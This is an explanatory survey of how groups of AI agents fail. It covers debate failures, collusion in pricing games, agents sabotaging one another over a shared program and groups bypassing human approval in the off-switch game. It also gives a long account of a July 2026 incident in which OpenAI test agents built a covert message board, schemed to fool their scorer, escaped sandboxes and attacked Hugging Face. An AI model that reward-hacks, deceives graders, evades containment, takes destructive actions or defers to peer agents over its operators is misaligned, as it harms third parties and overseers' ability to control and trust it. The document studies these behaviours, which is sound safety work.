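
An agent that receives conflicting reports has to decide which to trust. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts. As the rate of lying rose, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed at about 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

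Anthropic's test with hidden facts required the opposite skill. The agent with a decisive fact had to realise that it mattered and insist on it, and the others had to give it more weight than what they all already knew. Most groups of agents failed, and groups of people make the same mistake.

Telling agents to be more sceptical would help against the lying scout, but it could make groups even more likely to dismiss the member who has the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on the source and the situation, as it does in human institutions. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. A team of agents could record whose reports proved right, but Anthropic does not report testing anything like this.

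### What goes wrong in failed runs

The studies above mostly introduced errors on purpose. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead examined what went wrong in seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks, using six human experts. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. System design problems include vague instructions and unclear roles. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the analysis eventually covered more than 1,600 transcripts. It also points out that the taxonomy doesn't let a developer predict from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures to expect.

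*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong output, was the failure that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83 and 43 per cent for Kimi-K2, and 94 and 50 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this gap is inevitable, because when a run ends with a wrong answer, an agent has usually approved it.

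Such failures are easy to miss because failed runs often finish without any error signal, as *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found. *MAESTRO* also found that language models can assign different causes to the same failed run, even when given the same final answer and the same correct answer. Counts of failure types that rely on a model's labels are therefore less precise than they look.

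Pitre and colleagues studied debates, in which agents see one another's answers and can revise their own. They compared 500 debates that ended correctly with 3,211 that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
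| Wrong view of the question that persists | 8% | 60% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

The last row is partly a matter of definition, since a debate that ends wrong has not recovered. The first two rows are more informative. Faulty reasoning was as common in successful debates as in failed ones, and 91 per cent of successful debates contained at least one error. The two groups differed in what the agents did after a mistake. Many of the problems with agreement appeared in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

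The debates used open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and most tasks were questions with short answers. Agents that work together through files over many hours may fail in other ways.

### When a second agent's review helps

The calculation at the start assumed that a check only ever repairs errors. But as IE-Prop's third case shows, a reviewer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a share *q* of answers is right before the review. The reviewer repairs a share *d* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Accuracy improves only if

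*d* / *f* > *q* / (1 − *q*).

When 98 per cent of steps are right, there are 49 right steps for every wrong one, so a reviewer that repairs 80 per cent of errors does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 1.6 per cent of the right steps. When only half the steps are right, the reviewer helps as long as it repairs a larger share of the wrong steps than it spoils of the right ones. Review is therefore most useful where agents often go wrong, and a reviewer of reliable work has to be very careful about what it changes.

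The debates of Pitre and colleagues fit this pattern. Across six sets of questions, 39 per cent of debates started with a right majority, and 56 per cent ended with the right answer. Groups that started with a wrong majority ended up right about a third of the time, and only 9 per cent of those that started with a right majority ended up wrong. But on questions about ethics, 70 per cent of groups started with a right majority and only about 61 per cent ended up right. Overall, debate helped more than the paper's emphasis on failure suggests. The figures do not show whether a single agent with the same number of tokens would have improved as much.

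Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. Suppose an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and a reviewer approves 95 per cent of right answers. If the reviewer approves only 20 per cent of wrong answers, its approval raises the chance that the answer is right to 95 per cent. If the reviewer shares the first agent's blind spots and approves 90 per cent of wrong answers, its approval raises the chance only to 81 per cent. Someone who knows only that the two agents agree cannot tell which kind of reviewer approved the answer. The agents' own confidence doesn't help either, because Pitre and colleagues found that it rose during debates even when the answers were wrong.

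Letting agents look up new evidence reduced failures more than adding agents did. On two sets of questions, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 per cent, while increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. In larger teams, reasoning errors were less common, but the group more often suppressed a right answer held by a minority.

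A reviewer also needs the power to stop a bad message. Xie and colleagues built software that sits between agents and splits each message into separate claims. It passes on claims that match a record of confirmed facts, sends back those that contradict it for rewriting, and either checks the rest or labels them as uncertain, depending on the setting. On average, it kept a false claim out of the final result in 89 to 94 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent when agents reviewed their own messages.

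Most of that difference comes from tests with deliberately disguised claims. When the false claim was plain, self-review kept it out in 73 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the framework, and the new layer did so in 93 to 100 per cent. The layer used 21,000 to 58,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with 13,000 for self-review. When the layer could detect false claims but not block them, only 3 per cent of runs stayed free of them, about the same as with no protection.

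The layer checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built for it, and few real jobs have one. But in the payment job, an agent could run last month's refunds through both the old and new libraries and compare the totals. If the totals differ, the comparison reveals the rounding mistake, no matter how many agents have repeated it.

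## Conflict, collusion and other group behaviour

A group of agents can cause harm even when each agent follows its own rules. If ten purchasing agents may each spend £1,000 and the company has only £5,000, all ten can stay within their limits and still bankrupt it. Researchers say a property "composes" if a group has it whenever every member has it. Staying within a spending limit does not compose here, but a single limit shared by all ten agents would solve the problem.

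Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that many safety properties also fail to compose. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as willingness to accept correction, or have dangerous abilities that none of them has. One of his examples is the group of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

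The claim covers two situations. An agent may misbehave only when other agents are present, so testing it alone would miss the problem. Or, as with the purchasing agents, each agent may behave acceptably and the harm may come only from the combination, so no single transcript shows a violation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that, conversely, bad behaviour by the parts need not produce a bad result overall. For example, competition can lead shops that all want high prices to offer low ones.

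### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Anderson traces the warning to Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even agents that faithfully serve their users can produce disastrous results together. They distinguish three kinds of failure, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either rule would have worked if both copies had followed it, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in only 2.

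A conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In a test called GovSim, agents share a resource such as a fishing lake, and each gains by taking more. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

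Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what people want.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested how agents handle a conflict by giving three instances of the same model incompatible jobs. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a machine all three could access, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting four hours.

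An agent might install its Rust version and find minutes later that a TypeScript version had replaced it. The agents, whichever model they ran on, quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although a sensible explanation would be that someone else had received a different order. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that locking the others out might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the live system unusable.

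Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up (passivity), or all three agreed on a way to settle the dispute (a truce). The rest were never settled. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

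The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs, one of its agents locked the others out and later reversed this. On a company's live system, the lockout might have caused damage before the agent reversed it.

Agents that reached a truce also did not always leave the decision to a person. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which version of the program performed best. In one contest, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions under a procedure the agents had invented.

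### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a simulated market. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, called Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

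The agents had no direct channel, but they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Sellers can collude without talking if the game is repeated and nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose *n* sellers charge a high price and share a profit of *P* per round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes almost all of *P* once, but the others then drop their prices to cost and nobody earns anything more. A seller that keeps its price high for *T* rounds earns *TP*/*n*, which is more than *P* whenever *T* is greater than *n*. Colluding is therefore more profitable for three sellers if they expect the game to last more than three rounds, and for eight sellers if they expect more than eight.

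Matching prices do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. A shared price well above 10 would suggest collusion, but Anthropic gives no price level for the version without a private channel. The explicit agreements are therefore stronger evidence.

Similar behaviour appeared in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. According to Anderson, Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without this material. This suggests that a developer's training choices matter as well as the competitive setting, but it doesn't show which of the two kinds of training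 contributed more.

### Ethical limits in organisations of agents

In the market and the migration test, the agents had competing goals. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups whose members worked towards the same goal. It compared a single agent with a group running the same model, usually Claude Opus 4.1.

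In ten of the twelve tasks, the group was a consultancy whose members had roles such as research director or cost analyst and exchanged emails to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases that US agencies had brought against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goals through discriminatory lending, which led to a $355 million settlement. In the other two tasks, a team of coding agents built software. One program recommended news articles and had to maximise views, but false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis within a limited budget.

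On average, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, a language model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. The groups scored 2.92 points lower than the single agent, partly because single agents refused more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups also rated the groups' proposals lower, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

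The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider them. Second, limits tended to get lost when nobody wrote them into a subtask, much as a new teammate in the payment job can miss the order about the customer database.

Objections also had little effect. Agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders, so the final proposal came mostly from those who had gone along with the request. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without comment. The researchers also tried 90 different forms of consultancy, but the structure made little difference to the gap.

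Because Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that profit and ethics conflict, a system that is better at reaching the business goal will tend to score worse on ethics. The results for the newer Claude Opus 4.5 are consistent with this. The table shows the group's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
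|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between a single agent and a group almost vanished in two of the three settings, but so did the group's business advantage. In the third setting, the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a group, so the gap stayed the same.

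The researchers found a similar gap for Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often could not follow the instructions for working in a group. The study therefore shows that a group can behave worse than the same model working alone, but not that groups usually do.

### Agents that would each wait for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gave a reason an agent might accept this. The agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off, and it does not know whether the action would help or harm. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the person will allow good actions and stop bad ones.

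Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether this still holds when there are two agents. They assume that the person sometimes makes mistakes and approves an action of value *u* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*u*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. Suppose the agent's estimate of the value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A single agent then prefers to wait as long as *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, this range runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Above it, the agent is confident enough to act without asking.

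In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait, because it expects waiting to be worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. The table shows what agents 1 and 2 expect, in that order, when both campaigns are possible.

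| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Suppose both agents begin by waiting. Agent 1 can improve its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, because it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. Once both have launched, neither gains by going back to waiting. Both have bypassed the manager, although each would have waited if it had been the only one with a campaign. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

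The example depends on narrow margins and a rather unreliable manager, who approves a campaign worth 1 only 73 per cent of the time. If the manager never made mistakes, the problem would disappear in this model, because an agent could never do worse by waiting.

The problem also disappears when the two actions together are worth exactly the sum of their separate values. Each agent's decision then adds the same amount to all of the other's options, so it cannot change which option is best. But even a small departure from that sum can change an agent's choice. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 would wait if it were alone. If the other agent launches, the first agent's campaign becomes worth 0.55, so it launches too.

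An earlier version of the paper describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues give each system a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should wait if it trusts the other to wait, and act if it does not. Communication might help, but their model leaves it out and makes both systems choose simultaneously. The paper shows that correctable agents can form a group that is not correctable, but it does not test whether language models behave this way.

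### How far the results carry over

Most of these experiments put agents in situations where conflict or collusion was likely. In the migration test, the three instructions could not all be carried out, so some conflict was unavoidable, but the agents could have asked a person what to do before they sabotaged one another. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test. A company could easily give two agents conflicting orders by accident, for example if two managers did not know about each other's plans. In the pricing game, the agents' only goal was profit. An agent working for a real shop might also have instructions to obey competition law, and the experiment does not show whether that would be enough to prevent collusion.

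Using identical copies is a more serious limitation. Copies of one model can predict one another unusually well, which might make collusion easier than among agents from different companies. But similar agents do not always cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Mixed groups might therefore do better or worse than identical copies, and the driving experiment shows that different training can cause failures.

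The results for Mythos 5 suggest that newer models settle disputes better, and Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in two of three settings. These improvements count against the idea that groups of agents must behave badly. But Anthropic found that the ability to settle conflicts did not simply improve with other abilities. Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before looking for a peaceful solution, and a more capable model can use force sooner.

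### Cooperation, resistance and willingness to stop

Anderson argues that training to prevent one of these failures can encourage another. Training models to work as subagents makes teams more useful, but it may also teach a model to accept a task from any agent that offers one. OpenAI believes such training helped cause the deference to other agents seen in July.

Training against hostile agents should make a model harder to manipulate, but it might also lead it to keep pursuing its current goal when a person wants it to stop. Another risk is that the model learns to exploit others. In Vending-Bench Arena, a model trained partly to resist exploitation began to do this.

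In the migration test, an agent that readily gave way to the others would have ended the dispute quickly, but it might also have abandoned its user's task if an attacker's agent had asked it to. An agent that never gave way would resist the attacker, but it would also stay in conflict with the agents it works alongside and perhaps resist a person trying to switch it off.

The solution seems to be an agent that stops when its operator tells it to but is much more cautious about requests from other agents. It would need a reliable way to tell the operator's messages from those of other agents, but Claude Code's message labels work only inside Anthropic's own software. An agent that stops to ask a person whenever orders conflict also loses some of the independence that makes it useful on long jobs.

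If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, an agent may learn to exaggerate what it did or hide its work so that others cannot claim credit for it. Anderson warns that adding a language model to penalise such behaviour may not help. As long as the behaviour still leads to high rewards, training can teach agents to hide it better, or even to collude in deceiving the model that grades them.

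## Agents that coordinated without permission in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant each to work alone. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told the agents to exchange messages or to take part in the attack.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, one of them a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, most of which an AI model read for the researchers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment, but it set the period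 they studied and could remove confidential details.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task presents a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, the "flag". The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. This share may be lower than the creators' estimate because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by obtaining the flag another way.

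OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the limits of what the models could do.

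The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a store of software packages it ran internally. Many sandboxes shared this store, so agents that were supposed to be isolated could notice one another there.

### Warning signs in May and June

Agents had already used the store to communicate during training. On 12 May, one of them could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the notes.

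OpenAI's staff saw several signs of this before the July attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not recognise the importance of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym agents that used the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
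| 4–5 July | The store crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found signs that agents had taken administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff did not yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for containment and alignment, and they repaired the store as they would after an ordinary security breach. The repair wiped the old messages but did not change the model, which OpenAI had trained while the message board existed and agents could reach the internet. The tests resumed with the same kind of agent, the same impossible tasks and a new store to explore.

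OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI now says some early signs should have led to a response sooner. It has since written clearer rules on who must respond to such signs and who can stop a run.

### How a division of labour arose

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas in the rebuilt store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never used this message board.

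Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to deceive this check because they did not know that OpenAI had not included it in its own version.

The imagined check also gave agents with different tasks a common problem. The agents called one of their number "poisoned" once it had seen the calculated flag, because a scorer that read its transcript would see how it got the answer. A general method for fooling the scorer would help every agent on the board, so it made sense for them to divide the work of finding one.

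About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings. The new agent reasoned that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything", and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one, some tried to alter the record of their actions, and some tried to interfere with the scoring.

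Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received work from it often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment traceable to the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent. The coordinator was clearly important, but most assignments came from other agents, and different coordinators led the later attack.

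The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan, and they named owners for shared files. Once, a file disappeared and its owner did not answer. A teammate looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another time, an agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered in time.

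Such rules also failed in other ways. Agents ignored requests to pause and overwrote one another's work. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. The agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents posted the keys needed to check signatures and sent 429 signed messages, although one agent acted on a signature apparently without checking it.

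### Agents that risked their own tasks

The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so an agent working alone could not observe it. With the board, an agent could leave behind a program that reported on the scorer to the other agents. The agent that left the program would never benefit from the report, and the program might interfere with the scoring and make that agent fail.

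The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents for such experiments among those with little budget left. One agent agreed to a test that would probably destroy its only chance of solving its task, and reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to put the test off for two hours, another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was poisoned anyway and that the result could save hundreds. It seems to have given in, though the investigators could not confirm that it ran the test. In an earlier experiment, an agent tried to force a reset of its own environment and never posted again, and the others warned against repeating the attempt.

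Wijk and colleagues see substantial altruism towards other agents in this reasoning. Many volunteers already expected to fail, so the sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. But an agent concerned only with its own score would still have had no reason to volunteer.

The willingness to help also had limits. The agent that first suggested reporting on the scorer deleted its program minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the program carried a risk of more than 10 per cent and would add little to what the group already knew.

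One of these experiments eventually revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The investigators think that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, probably could not have reached some of the group's results. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

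### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model's attempts at a related test, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day an agent found 14 working credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return internal data, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a server. By then about 60 per cent of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face.

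The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, at the height of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators. Neither company's staff stopped them. The investigators suspect that some outside process did, but they do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI.

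OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first breach, when a security tool detected unusual use of credentials for the store. The same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

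### Why nearly all the agents on the board joined

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. More than 90 per cent joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. The share was about 20 per cent when an agent confirmed it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, and rose steeply within hours.

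These 533 agents were not typical of the agents in the test. Most of the board's users had impossible tasks, and all 533 had spent hours among agents sharing ways to cheat. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows how an attack spread through a group that was already breaking the rules, not how often the same model would attack a company if it worked alone.

The investigators also had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

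| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

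The model labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier runs as the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions, though OpenAI also acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. The motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not have stopped agents that already had a correct flag and wanted to make it look legitimate. However, the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, and the motives overlap, since a record of an earlier run might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had graded it.

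The agents often did not know how the attack would help. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server had read that a search of similar records had found nothing, but thought other records might contain something new. It had a large budget and reasoned that it could "help broader ecosystem".

### Deference to other agents

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was attacking external systems beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the target program. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the peer had no more authority than it did.

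The same deference could also hold agents back. One agent found that it could send emails from a system the group had broken into, and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset. It asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials was itself helping to break into a company's servers, but it vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), so the email was never sent.

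Some agents refused to take part in the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical." But such concerns rarely changed what agents did, and no agent warned a human. The investigators found only three to six agents in all the transcripts that considered warning one. Some of these reasoned that reporting the problem was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. Others raised the matter on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

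These passages show that other agents' messages influenced decisions, but not how much of the mass participation came from agents following others. Only a quarter of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Nearly all ran on the same model, had similar tasks and read the same news of a successful exploit, so many might have reached the same conclusion without following anyone. A controlled test could give agents the same exploit and vary whether they learn that others are using it.

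### What training contributed

OpenAI traces the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It found increasing signs of reward hacking during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which strengthened this behaviour.

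Persistence made such behaviour more likely because agents kept working when they had no legitimate way forward. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The more reasoning effort OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find and use the board.

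Part of this effect may come from the length of the runs. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding the board in any hour, it has an 8 per cent chance over eight hours and a 52 per cent chance over three days, even if its attitude to rules never changes. But an agent that stopped and reported an impossible task would not have kept searching for three days. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

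OpenAI believes that training agents to delegate contributed to the unauthorised communication. This training gives agents an official tool for exchanging information. During training, some agents without the tool wrote notes into shared systems, often as a memory for themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began collaborating there. If this helped them solve a task, the reward made them more likely to do it again.

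In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that delegation training was the cause, but does not prove it. The improvised message boards worked during that training, so the model could have learned directly that using them helped, even without being taught to delegate. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the delegation tasks, and with no message board available to either.

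Training to collaborate could also explain why agents followed instructions from agents they weren't working with. An assignment in the official tool comes from an agent on the same job, but one on the message board could come from any agent, and the models did not reliably tell the difference. OpenAI says it is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### Similar behaviour in British tests

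Britain's AI Security Institute also saw agents overstep their limits in cyber tests in July 2026. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent), and some instances used public code repositories to coordinate. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's figures, which count the agents that used a particular message board.

The British tests matter mainly because they show that agents can find ways to communicate outside OpenAI's software store. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Blocking one channel therefore solves only part of the problem, since agents could communicate through almost any system that several of them can write to and read from.

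### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI treats the incident mainly as a security failure combined with reward hacking. In its technical report, the company calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once: impossible tasks, very long runs and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also stresses that its products have protections these tests lacked. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products.

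That result is preliminary, and a group may not become safer by the same factor as each of its members. Even if only seven agents had been willing to attack instead of 700, one of them might still have found the first way in and posted it for the others. But most agents that read the post would then have been unwilling to use it. OpenAI's figure describes how often agents misbehave. Measuring how far the misbehaviour spreads would require testing whole groups.

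The case is limited evidence about products because it involved a research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. One of its agents reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data. Both ran without the model's usual safeguards. The hacking test also made an attack more likely than in ordinary work, because the agents' task was to exploit software. But in May, agents acted without permission during tasks that didn't involve hacking. The unauthorised notes began when a protein file was missing, and another agent tried to break out of its sandbox while filling in a spreadsheet.

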